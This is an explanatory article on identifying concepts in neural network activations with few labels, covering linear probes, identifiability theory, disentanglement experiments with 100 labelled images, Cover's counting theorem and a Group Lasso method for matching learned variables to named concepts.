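# How few labelled examples identify the internal concepts of a neural model

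## What it takes to identify a concept inside a network

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activation for that input. Researchers search these activations for concepts, which are properties of the input or of the network's own state that a person can name and label, such as "striped" or "this statement is false". If a concept varies along one line through the space of activations, the vector that points along that line is called its concept direction.

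Identifying a concept inside a network usually requires labelled examples, which are inputs for which someone has recorded the concept's value. Labelling takes time and sometimes expertise, and reliable labels are scarce for concepts such as dishonesty. The number of labelled examples a researcher needs depends on how much they have already learned from unlabelled data and on what they mean by "identify".

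Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customer messages, and an engineer wants to find where the model represents that a message is a complaint. She runs 200 messages through the model and labels each one as a complaint or not. For each message, she stores the activation at one layer, which is a list of 3,584 numbers. Then she trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the activation. Like most probes, hers is linear. It multiplies each of the 3,584 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and an offset, and predicts "complaint" if the total is above zero. The list of weights is her candidate for the concept direction.

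### Prediction, recovery and causal use

The weakest claim she might make is that the probe predicts the right label for messages not used in its training. To test this, she needs new labelled messages.

Recovery is the stronger claim that the probe has found the variable the model itself computes. Suppose nearly all the complaints among the engineer's 200 messages ask for a refund, and hardly any of the other messages do. A probe that tracks refund requests will then predict complaints well, even on new messages from the same inbox, though the model may represent complaints elsewhere or not at all. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) discusses this failure as concept leakage. In its example, a model learns "cow" from photographs taken in Switzerland, associates cows with mountains, and fails where that association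 does not hold. Evidence for recovery therefore has to distinguish the concept from variables correlated with it. The engineer could collect complaints that don't ask for a refund and refund requests from contented customers, or rely on a mathematical result that rules out the correlated variables.

The third claim, causal use, is that the model uses the variable to produce its reply. To test this, she has to intervene by changing the activation along the direction while the model reads a neutral message, then checking whether the reply turns apologetic. A model may carry a variable that it never uses. For instance, her probe might accurately detect whether a message is in capitals even though the capitals don't affect the reply. A successful intervention doesn't establish recovery either, since the reply may change only because her direction overlaps with the model's variable for refunds.

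### What "identifiable" means

Unlabelled messages are cheap, so it is natural to ask how far they can go alone. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the standard definition. A statistical model with parameters θ is identifiable if two different parameter values never produce the same distribution of observations:

P_θ₁(x) = P_θ₂(x) for all x implies θ₁ = θ₂.

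Identifiability is defined over the whole data distribution, which one could know only from infinite data, so if a concept is not identifiable, more data of the same kind cannot make it identifiable.

Their small example is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish two settings with the same ratio. For example, a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4 both give heads in about 69 per cent of tosses.

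The tosses do determine the ratio of μ to σ, though. The parameters are identifiable up to a transformation, meaning that the data determine them except for a stated class of changes, here multiplying μ and σ by the same positive number. Fokkema and colleagues write the general condition as P_θ(X) = P_θ′(X) implies θ ~ θ′, where ~ joins parameter values that differ only by a change in the permitted class. For the variables inside a network, the usual classes are reordering, rescaling, and nonlinearly transforming each variable separately, and a claim to have recovered the variables is incomplete without a statement of which class applies.

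### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the variables

Let an activation be a mixture of two underlying variables, z₁ for how strongly the customer complains and z₂ for how urgent the message is. Let both be standard Gaussian (normal, with mean 0 and variance 1) and independent of each other. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

u = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Each new variable has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance means independence, so u and v are also independent standard Gaussian variables. This also follows from the joint density of z₁ and z₂, (1/2π)·exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the sum of squares, and the rotation leaves that sum unchanged. Any activation that is a function of z₁ and z₂ is also a function of u and v. A message that scores 1 for complaint and 1 for urgency scores 0 and 1.41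 on the new pair, and the unlabelled activations don't show which description is the model's own. In general, a vector of independent standard Gaussian variables keeps its distribution under every orthogonal transformation, in any number of dimensions (Forré, 2026, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*).

Gaussian variables are a special case, at least when the mixing is linear. Two independent variables spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square, and rotating the points by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. The rotated variables u and v are dependent, since u has to be 0 when v reaches its largest value, √2. Unlabelled data are therefore enough to show that u and v are the wrong pair. In 1994 the statistician Pierre Comon published a theorem that extends this result to independent sources of which at most one is Gaussian. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for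 Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) explains that the proof relies on the fact that two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that enters both sums is Gaussian. Methods that use this are called independent component analysis. They don't determine the order of the variables, or the scale, sign and zero point of each.

When the mixing is nonlinear, requiring independence is no longer enough to identify the original variables. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing functions. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the construction to Georges Darmois, in 1952. It starts with any two quantities, x₁ and x₂, and replaces each value of x₂ with its percentile among the cases that share the same value of x₁. These percentiles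 are spread evenly from 0 to 1 whatever x₁ is, so they are independent of x₁. The same method works after almost any initial transformation of the data, so almost any quantity can pass for one of the independent variables.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied disentanglement, the attempt to learn a representation in which each variable tracks one underlying factor. They assumed at least two independent factors, with density p(z) = p(z₁)·…·p(z_d), and proved that there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z.

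The proof extends the rotation trick to other distributions. It converts each factor to its percentile, then to the standard Gaussian value at that percentile, rotates the results with a matrix that has no zero entries, and reverses the first two conversions. For example, if two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 have the values 0.84 and 0.50, their Gaussian values are about 0.99 and 0. A 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.70 and 0.70, and reversing the conversions gives 0.76 and 0.76. If only the first factor drops to 0.50, both new variables drop to 0.50. A linear method can separate evenly spread factors, but once the mixing may be nonlinear, the rotation trick works on them as well as on Gaussian ones.

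*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that an unlimited supply of images would not help. But the theorem concerns arbitrary data and methods without built-in preferences, and real data may have structure that favours the right solution. To look for signs of this in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets. They found that the random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and that they could not pick out the good models without labels.

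Additional information narrows the possibilities. Hyvärinen and colleagues review cases in which the observations form a time series. If each variable depends strongly enough on its own past and is far enough from Gaussian, the data determine the variables up to their order and a monotonic transformation of each. Recovery is also possible if the variances change between known stretches of time, though the simplest such models recover only the squares of the variables, so −2 cannot be distinguished from 2. More generally, *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) proves that the variables can be recovered, up to a separate invertible transformation of each, if an observed auxiliary variable affects their distributions in a sufficiently strong and diverse way. For the engineer, this might be the month in which a message arrived, which she has without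 labelling anything.

Labels are another way around the impossibility theorem. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) note in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* that the theorem no longer applies once someone has observed values of the factors. Their study used as few as 100 labelled images.

### How many labels remove each ambiguity

Suppose d variables M₁, …, M_d, learned from unlabelled data, match d named concepts C₁, …, C_d up to some class of transformation. Suppose also that each labelled case has exact scores for all d concepts, and that the cases are generic, meaning free of coincidences such as two variables with equal values. Elementary algebra then gives the number of labelled cases needed to determine the match.

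| What remains open | Relation | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Order | each C is one of the M | 1 |
| Order, and a separate scale for each variable | C = s·M for some M | 2 |
| Order, scale and zero point | C = s·M + b for some M | 3 |
| Any invertible linear map | C₁, …, C_d are weighted sums of all the M | d |
| Any invertible map | unrestricted | no finite number |

An example with three variables shows why. The concepts are complaint, urgency and formality, and the engineer does not know that complaint = 2·M₃, urgency = −M₁ and formality = 3·M₂.

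| Message | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ | Complaint | Urgency | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −6 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 3 |

If the learned values were in an unknown order but not rescaled, she could match them by eye to message A's labels, 4, 2 and 1. When the scales are also unknown, all six possible matchings fit message A. Complaint, for example, could be 4·M₁, 8·M₂ or 2·M₃. She can find the right matching with message B, because the ratio between a concept's values on two messages does not depend on the scale. From A to B, the complaint score and M₃ both fall to a quarter of their values, while M₁ triples and M₂ doubles, so M₃ must represent complaint. If the zero point is unknown too, she can't rely on these ratios and needs a third message to compare differences.

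Suppose complaint can be any weighted sum a₁M₁ + a₂M₂ + a₃M₃. Messages A and B give two equations for three unknown weights. The true weights (0, 0, 2) satisfy both, but so do (−7, 22, 0), which give no weight to M₃, the only variable that matters. On message C the false weights give 15 where the label is 4, and adding this third equation leaves the true weights as the only solution. In d dimensions each concept has d unknown weights, so the engineer needs d linearly independent cases, or d + 1 if there is also an offset. Labelling the other concepts would not reduce this number for complaint.

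If she allows any invertible map, three messages settle very little. The curve

complaint = 2·M₃ + 0.5·(M₃ − 4)(M₃ − 1)(M₃ − 2)

rises throughout, so it is invertible, and it agrees with all three labels. At M₃ = 10 it gives 236, where the true relation gives 20. However many labels she adds, there are other curves that pass through every labelled point and part ways in between. Only a restriction on the shape of the map, such as a limit on how sharply it may bend, makes a finite number of labels useful.

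The two rotated Gaussian variables fall between these cases. If the engineer knows that the change is a pure rotation, she needs only one labelled message. For example, if the message's labelled scores are 1 and 1 and its learned values are 0 and 1.41, the angle must be 45 degrees. If a mirror image is also possible, she needs a second labelled message.

Yes-or-no variables need more cases than the first row of the table suggests, because variables with only two possible values inevitably take the same value in some cases. Telling d such variables apart takes at least log₂ d cases, since each variable needs its own pattern of yes and no across the cases. For 3,584 variables that is 12 well-chosen cases, compared with 3,584 exact scores for an unknown linear map. Noise in the activations adds estimation error, which none of these counts include.

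### When a perfect fit means nothing

The engineer has 200 yes-or-no labels and 3,584 unknown weights. Each label only restricts the weights to those that put the message on the correct side of the probe's boundary. This is a weaker constraint than an equation, and many different sets of weights satisfy it.

A theorem in geometry measures this freedom. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, used it to work out how many patterns a linear classifier can separate. Take N points in d dimensions, in general position, which means that no d of them are linearly dependent. Of the 2^N ways to split them into two classes, a flat boundary through the origin can produce exactly

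C(N, d) = 2·[ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ].

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. A labelling of the old points extends to two labellings of the larger set if a boundary that produces it can pass through the new point, because shifting that boundary slightly puts the new point in either class. Otherwise it extends to only one. A boundary forced through a given point has one less dimension to move in, so C(N, d−1) of the old labellings extend in two ways. This gives C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), from which the formula follows.

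A probe with an offset works like a probe without one in d + 1 dimensions, so d + 1 replaces d in the formula. General position now means that no d + 1 points lie on a common flat boundary. If N is at most d + 1, the bracket contains every term of the binomial sum, so the total is 2^N and the probe can fit any labelling. In two dimensions, if no three points lie on one line, a straight line can produce all 8 labellings of three points but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four.

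With activations of 3,584 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 3,585 messages. The engineer could toss a coin for each of her 200 labels, and some probe would fit them all. Beyond that limit, a probe can still fit about 98 per cent of all labellings of 7,000 messages, but only half of the labellings of 7,170 and fewer than one in 200 of the labellings of 7,400. Cover therefore put the natural capacity of a linear classifier at two patterns per free parameter.

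A perfect fit to the labelled messages also doesn't determine how new ones should be classified. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) defines a new point as ambiguous if one perfectly fitting boundary puts it in the first class and another puts it in the second. As long as N is no greater than d, every new point in general position is ambiguous. So after 200 labels, for any new message, some probe that fits every label classifies it as a complaint and another does not. If labels are assigned at random, the share of new points that are ambiguous is C(N, d)/C(N, d+1), which for large d is approximately 1/(N/d − 1) once N exceeds 2d. With ten labelled messages per dimension, or 35,840 in all, about one new message in nine would still be ambiguous.

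Those shares are for arbitrary labels. Cover left out two things that help in practice. Members of a category tend to bunch together, and training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the two classes. Activations may also lie close to a space of far fewer than 3,584 dimensions, which lowers the number of messages a probe can fit regardless of their labels. So the engineer's probe, trained on 200 labelled messages, may well predict complaints in new ones, but its perfect score on those 200 is no evidence that it does. If she shuffles the labels among the messages and trains again, the new probe can fit them equally well, yet it should do no better than chance on new messages.

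## One hundred labelled images and the factors of variation

If unlabelled data have already been used to condense each input to a few variables, labels are needed mainly to determine which variable tracks which concept. That is far less to determine than 3,584 weights. Locatello and colleagues (2020) tested how much 100 or 1,000 labelled images help in this situation by training more than 52,000 models on four collections of images.

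The images in each collection differ in a few known properties, or factors of variation. dSprites shows flat shapes, with one image for each combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, or 737,280 images in total. Shapes3D shows a solid object in a simple room, Cars3D shows 183 types of car from different angles, and SmallNORB contains photographs of toys under controlled lighting. A hundred images make up about 0.01 per cent of dSprites, 0.02 per cent of Shapes3D, 0.4 per cent of SmallNORB and 0.5 per cent of Cars3D. A full label gives the value of every factor, so a full dSprites label has five values.

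### Two uses for the labels

The models are variational autoencoders. An encoder network turns an image x into a short list of latent variables z, ten in this study, and a decoder network tries to rebuild the image from them. For each image the encoder gives a probability distribution q(z|x) over the latent variables, and training maximises the average over all images of

L = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

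The first term is high when the decoder assigns a high probability to the original image. In the second, KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, and p(z) is a fixed distribution, usually of independent standard Gaussian variables. The encoder can only convey information about an image by moving q(z|x) away from p(z), so this term penalises it for doing so.

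The study used four variants that add a further penalty to encourage separate variables. For example, β-VAE penalises information in the latent variables more heavily, while FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence between them. The impossibility theorem applies to all these penalties, and in practice some training runs separate the factors while others mix them.

One use of the labels is to choose among finished models. For each variant, Locatello and colleagues trained 36 models without labels, using six strengths of the penalty and six random seeds. They scored all 36 on the labelled images and kept the best.

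The other use is to train on the labels. The objective becomes

maximise L − β·R_u − γ·R_s, where

R_s = −Σᵢ [cᵢ·log σ(rᵢ) + (1 − cᵢ)·log(1 − σ(rᵢ))].

R_u is the variant's own penalty, and R_s is a second penalty that applies only to labelled images. The weights β and γ set the strength of the two penalties. In R_s, cᵢ is the value of factor i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, rᵢ is the encoder's mean for latent variable i, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the same range. R_s is lowest when σ(rᵢ) equals cᵢ. If the label is 0.75, the penalty is 0.56 when σ(rᵢ) is also 0.75 and 1.11 when it is 0.25. Because the formula always compares factor i with latent variable i, it also fixes the order of the latent variables. Of the 100 labelled images, 90 were used for training and 10 for choosing among the trained models.

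For comparison, the study also trained encoders on the labelled images alone, without a decoder. On SmallNORB, these encoders separated the factors less well than the models that used unlabelled images too. The labels were useful largely because those models had learned much of what they needed from the unlabelled images.

### Scoring a model with 100 labels

Choosing a model requires a score that a researcher can compute from a small labelled sample. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap, or MIG. The mutual information I(z_j; v_k) is the amount by which knowing latent variable z_j reduces uncertainty about factor v_k. For each factor, MIG takes the latent variable with the most information about it, subtracts the information in the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy H(v_k), which is the uncertainty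 there was to begin with. The score is the average over all K factors:

MIG = (1/K)·Σ_k [I(best; v_k) − I(runner-up; v_k)] / H(v_k).

Suppose the images show objects in two sizes and two colours, with size and colour each coded as 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. Each factor then has an entropy of one bit. The table compares three models with two latent variables each.

| Latent variables | Bits about size | Bits about colour | MIG |
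|---|---|---|---|
| size; colour | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| size; size + colour | 1 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| size + colour; size − colour | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

The sum of size and colour is 0, 1 or 2. A sum of 0 or 2 reveals the size, but half the time the sum is 1 and the two sizes are equally likely, so on average the sum gives half a bit of information about size. The model in the last row has lost no information, since adding its two variables and halving the result gives the size. It scores zero because it has mixed the factors, much as the 45-degree rotation mixed complaint and urgency. A model that stored every factor in two identical variables would also score zero.

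The SAP score, from *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017), also compares the best latent variable with the runner-up, but by how well each predicts the factor. In the few-label study, this meant training a linear classifier for each pair of latent variable and factor. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) describes the usual procedure, which uses 10,000 images to train the classifiers and 5,000 to test them. A sample of 100 images is far too small when a factor has many values. Cars3D has 183 car types, so at least 83 of them are missing from the sample.

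MIG is computed from an estimate of how often the values of a latent variable and a factor occur together, without a classifier. A hundred images give only a rough estimate, but the error tends to affect the best and second-best variables alike, so subtracting one score from the other should remove part of it. The estimate also only has to be accurate enough to rank the models correctly.

To check the ranking, Locatello and colleagues scored every model again on 10,000 test images with six different measures. On dSprites, MIG computed from 100 labels gave much the same ranking as five of the six. So did DCI disentanglement, which measures whether each latent variable matters for predicting only one factor. The SAP score agreed with the test scores much less closely at 100 labels. Its agreement improved considerably with 1,000 labels, and also with 100 when the researchers merged each factor's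 values into at most five groups, which made the classification easier.

### Exact, coarse, noisy and partial labels

The study compared the two uses of labels by repeatedly drawing a data set and a test score at random and recording which method did best. It did this for exact labels and for three kinds of imperfect labels.

| Labels on 100 images | Share of trials won by training on the labels |
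|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5% |
| Binned: at most five values per factor | 64.8% |
| Noisy: each value has a 10% chance of being random | 67.5% |
| Partial: only two factors, drawn at random | 50.0% |

In the other trials, choosing among models trained without labels did better. With partial labels, training on them had an advantage only at 1,000 images, where it did better in 62.6 per cent of trials.

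The advantage also depends on the score used to select a model. With 100 exact labels, training on them beat selection by SAP in 72 to 82 per cent of comparisons within each variant, but beat selection by MIG in only 54 to 65 per cent. With partial labels, training beat selection by MIG in 34 to 48 per cent of comparisons, so selection was better for all four variants. A researcher who has labelled only two factors in 100 images would therefore do better to use the labels for selecting a model than for training one. With 1,000 exact labels, training beat selection by MIG in about three-quarters of comparisons.

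These percentages compare two ways of using the same labels, so the evidence on which kind of label is best comes from the rankings. Binned labels ranked the models about as well as exact ones, noisy labels did slightly worse, and partial labels did worst, though their rankings still agreed fairly well with the test scores. Locatello and colleagues therefore advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely.

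In dSprites, exact horizontal and vertical positions carry log₂(32 × 32) = 10 bits per image, and coarse labels for all five factors carry at most log₂(3 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5), or about 10.9 bits. The amounts are so close that they don't explain this advice. Exact positions don't help separate shape, size and rotation, but even a coarse size label is enough to show which latent variable changes with size.

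Training on the labels also relies on the order of each factor's values. The penalty R_s treats the values as points on a scale, which suits sizes and angles. When the researchers shuffled the numbering of the values, so that neighbouring numbers no longer meant similar sizes or angles, training on 100 labels beat selection by MIG in only 30 to 40 per cent of comparisons. Selection by MIG ignores the numbering, so it's the safer use of the labels for categories with no natural order.

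Nie, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *An Improved Semi-Supervised VAE for Learning Disentangled Representations*, used labels to train the decoder as well as the encoder. For each labelled image, the decoder receives the true factor values and learns to rebuild the image from them. In most of their tests, this separated the factors better than training only the encoder on the labels. However, they labelled between 1 and 2.5 per cent of each data set, which for dSprites means at least 7,300 images.

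### What the hundred labels left out

The labels in the few-label study came with the data sets, so nobody annotated images for it. The researchers simulated annotators' mistakes by replacing values at random. They did not test repeated mistakes, such as confusing two similar shapes, which people are more likely to make than random ones.

The data also suited the method. The factors varied independently, a short list of them accounted for the images, and every label covered the whole list except in the partial condition. Customer messages have no such list. An engineer might label complaint, urgency and formality but leave out dozens of other things that vary. Her labels would then be like those in the partial condition, where the results were weakest.

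The figure of 100 includes only the labels used to build or choose a model. Measuring how well the model had separated the factors required the 10,000 labelled test images. With only 100 labels, a researcher could pick the most promising of 36 models but would not know whether it was good enough.

Finally, these networks learned their ten variables under an objective that encouraged separation. A language model is trained for another purpose and its activations have thousands of dimensions, so the engineer would first have to learn a short list of variables from them. It is also easy to check what each latent variable causally controls in a variational autoencoder, because the decoder builds the image from these variables and the engineer can change one and look at the new image.

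### Pairs of images instead of labels

Comparing two images is often easier than labelling either. For example, collecting photographs of different people who wear the same glasses takes less effort than devising labels for styles of glasses. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) worked out what such comparisons can establish in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*. They divide disentanglement into two properties. A latent variable is consistent with a factor such as size if holding the variable fixed keeps size fixed, even when the other latent variables change. It is restricted to size if changing it changes only size.

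Shu and colleagues consider a model that reproduces the distribution of the images together with one of the following: labels for size, pairs of images known to share a size, or a record of which image in each pair shows the larger object. They prove that each of these guarantees consistency with size but does not guarantee restriction to it.

Size labels alone, however many, cannot rule out a model whose size variable also changes the colour. For the images with two sizes and two colours, let z₁ be the size code, and let z₂ be 0 when the size and colour codes match and 1 when they differ. A model with these variables can reproduce every image and every size label, and fixing z₁ fixes the size. But if z₂ stays at 0 while z₁ changes from 0 to 1, the image goes from size 0 and colour 0 to size 1 and colour 1.

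Pairs that differ only in size, by contrast, guarantee restriction but not consistency. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (Szabó, Hu and colleagues, 2017) calls this kind of failure the reference ambiguity. For example, a latent variable may control only the direction a car faces but have a different zero point for each car, so that the same value means "left" for one car and "right" for another.

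Covering every factor removes both problems. If every other latent variable is consistent with its own factor, changing z₁ can't alter any of those factors, so z₁ is restricted to size. In experiments on five data sets, Shu and colleagues found that pairs or rankings for every factor led to consistently high MIG scores. They also found that models trained for either consistency or restrictiveness on a single factor usually had the other property as well. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, so they attribute it to biases built into the models, but they don't identify the source of those biases.

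Researchers may not need to know which factor two images share. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) consider pairs of images that differ in only some factors, with no record of which ones. They prove that unlimited pairs determine the latent variables up to their order and a separate invertible transformation of each. The proof requires independent, continuous factors, a smooth and invertible relation between factors and images, and a known number of changed factors per pair. The set of shared factors must also vary enough between pairs to isolate each factor. For example, if one pair shares colour and shape and another shares colour and size, colour is the only factor that both share.

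Their practical method estimates how many factors changed between the two images. It encodes both images and measures how far apart the two distributions are for each latent variable. It then sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest distances, and gives both images a common value for every variable whose distance is below the threshold. With distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 5, the threshold is 2.55, so the method treats the first two variables as shared.

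On five data sets, including one of robot arm photographs, models trained this way separated the factors better than models trained on single images. They remained competitive with single-image models chosen using full labels, even though the models trained on pairs were chosen without any labels. The method worked best when few factors changed in each pair. An older method relied on knowing which factor had changed, and giving it this information for one factor made its results worse when others had changed too.

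These pairs reduce the need for labels, but someone still has to inspect the latent variables, or label a few images, to learn which factor each one represents. The theorem assumes unlimited pairs, and the experiments could generate them from known factors, so neither gives a number of pairs to compare with the hundred labels.

### Correlated factors and real cameras

Outside such collections, factors seldom vary independently. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of foot length and body height. A model with a separate, independent variable for each would generate short people with very long feet as readily as any other combination. Such people are rare in the data, so this model fits worse than one that mixes the two factors. The paper proves that if the factors are correlated and the model's latent variables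 are independent, a perfect fit requires mixing. The usual training objective then works against disentanglement.

They trained 4,260 models to see how much this matters. When they made object size and viewing angle strongly correlated in Shapes3D, the models typically used one latent variable for the common trend and another for departures from it. A score for how hard two factors are to separate rose from 0.08 to 0.38 for this pair, while the median for the other pairs stayed near 0.09. Standard measures that average over all the factors did not reveal the problem.

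Träuble and colleagues used 100 labels to correct much of the mixing between two latent variables after training. They used the labels to identify the two variables, fitted a linear regression from them to the true factors, and replaced them with the predictions. The score, for which lower is better, fell from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labels and to 0.15 with 1,000, but did not improve further with 10,000. This linear correction can fail if more than two latent variables carry the correlation, or if a factor such as colour has no natural order. Training on pairs that differed in one factor was more effective and often gave a perfect DCI score despite the correlation.

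More recent methods try to avoid the conflict by dropping the independence requirement. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) combines parts of different images' representations and requires only that the combinations be valid. When one to three pairs of factors in Shapes3D were correlated, the method's DCI score fell from 0.84 to about 0.80, which is less than it varied between three training runs on uncorrelated data.

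Even a full set of labels doesn't remove the difficulty. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) considers recordings of people's activities, where activity and identity are correlated because people have different habits. If one person mostly runs and another mostly walks, forcing the variable for activity to be independent of identity discards information about the activity. Making the variables independent only within finer subgroups would avoid this loss, but labels for those subgroups are often missing. Clustering the data is an imperfect substitute because a cluster that merges several subgroups can bring the correlation back.

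All of these methods are hard to test on realistic data, because testing them requires knowing the true factors. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses detailed simulations to provide about 200,000 images and 3 million video frames with known causes. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead uses a real device in which a camera photographs a coloured light through two polarising filters. The experimenters control all five factors, which are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters.

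They tested three methods that try to recover such factors from interventions, multiple views or changes over time, and none did so consistently. The method based on interventions reached an average correlation of 0.89 with the true factors on images from a noise-free simulator, but only 0.29 on 60,000 real images. The method based on multiple views, which extends the idea of paired images to readings from different instruments, recovered the colour of the light but not the filter angles. The images did contain the angles, since a supervised model with the same architecture could recover them. The experiment shows that the unlabelled stage, which keeps the number of labels low, can fail on a simple real system. It doesn't show how many labels the device would need, because none of the three is a few-label method.

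## Matching learned variables to named concepts

When the unlabelled stage succeeds, it leaves a list of unnamed variables. By simple algebra, naming them takes one to three labelled cases, but only if the labels and the learned variables are both exact. For noisy labels, Fokkema and colleagues give a method for matching variables to concepts and a bound on the number of labels it needs.

### Two steps

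The unlabelled step uses causal representation learning. These methods assume that an unknown invertible function generates each observation, such as an image, from d hidden variables, perhaps with some noise. The hidden variables may affect one another. An encoder learns variables M₁, …, M_d from the data. If the method's assumptions hold, each learned variable is a transformation of a different hidden variable, but which one is unknown.

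How much the data leave undetermined depends on the type of variable. For continuous variables, Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) explain in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* that the order of the variables and a separate transformation of each usually remain open. Even a fully linear model with perfect interventions on single variables leaves the order and scales open. For yes-or-no variables, they prove that the data determine everything except the order, apart from exceptional parameter values. Their model links each measurement to a few hidden variables, much as an exam question draws on a few skills.

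These methods need fewer concept labels, but the ones that Fokkema and colleagues use need other information. DMS-VAE uses a record of the actions that affected the hidden variables. CITRIS-VAE learns from sequences of images and a record of which variables an experimenter intervened on at each step. iVAE needs an auxiliary variable, such as the actions that DMS-VAE uses.

The labelled step takes n cases with scores for all d concepts and assumes that

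C_i = T_i(M_π(i)) + noise,

where π(i) is the number of the variable that matches concept i, and T_i converts that variable into the concept's score. The researcher has to find both π and T_i. Once π is known, finding T_i is an ordinary regression with one input.

### The Group Lasso and the assignment step

A researcher could find π by regressing each concept on all d variables and picking the variable with the largest coefficient. But with few labels, ordinary regression gives weight to variables that fit only by chance, and with fewer labels than variables, it has no unique solution. Fokkema and colleagues instead use the Group Lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty for each variable it includes.

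A function φ first turns each variable into p features. If p = 1, the only feature is the variable itself and T_i is a straight line. The experiments also use cubic splines with p = 8, which allow T_i to bend. Each variable M_j then has a group of p coefficients, β^j. For each concept, the method chooses the coefficients that minimise

(1/n)·Σ(label − prediction)² + λ√p·Σ_j ‖β^j‖,

where ‖β^j‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients in group j, and λ sets the price. Because the penalty adds up these lengths rather than their squares, it sets all the coefficients of a weak variable to exactly zero.

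When p = 1 and the variables are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the method moves each ordinary regression coefficient towards zero by λ/2, stopping at zero. Suppose the engineer wants to know which of three learned variables represents complaint, and ordinary regression gives coefficients of 0.1, −0.2 and 1.9. With λ = 0.6, these become 0, 0 and 1.6, so only the third variable remains.

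Doing this separately for each concept can match two concepts to the same variable. Suppose the engineer gets these lengths:

| Concept | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Urgency | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Formality | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |

Urgency and formality both have their largest value at M₁, so the assignment step chooses the one-to-one matching with the largest total across all the concepts. Matching urgency to M₁ and formality to M₂ gives 1.6 + 1.1 + 0.6 = 3.3, while swapping them gives 2.5, so formality is matched to M₂. Ten variables have 3,628,800 possible matchings, but a standard algorithm finds the best one without trying them all, in time that grows with the cube of the number of variables.

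### How many labels the theorem requires

The theorem bounds the error in the coefficients. Suppose each group's estimate is off by at most E, and the right group's true coefficients have length greater than 2E. The wrong groups have true coefficients of zero, so their estimates have length at most E. The right group's estimate is longer than 2E − E = E, so it is the longest. With p = 1, the matching is correct if every estimate is off by less than half the size of the right group's true coefficient.

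To reach accuracy E, it is enough to have

n ≥ 64c²σ²·[p + √(8p·log(d/δ)) + 8·log(d/δ)] / E²,

where log is the natural logarithm.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | labelled cases, each with a score for every concept |
| d | number of variables, and of concepts |
| p | features computed from each variable |
| σ | standard deviation of the noise in the scores |
| δ | allowed probability of any error in the matching |
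| E | allowed error in the coefficients of any one variable |
| c | 1 + 24/(7(a − 1)), where a reflects how weakly the variables are correlated |

The number a comes from a limit on how correlated the variables can be. If two variables always rise and fall together, no number of labels can show which of them represents the concept. With one feature per variable (p = 1), the theorem therefore requires the correlation between any two variables to be at most 1/(14a) in absolute value, for some a greater than 1, so correlations must stay below 1/14, or about 0.07. With p features per variable, the correlation between different features of two variables must be at most 1/(14ap).

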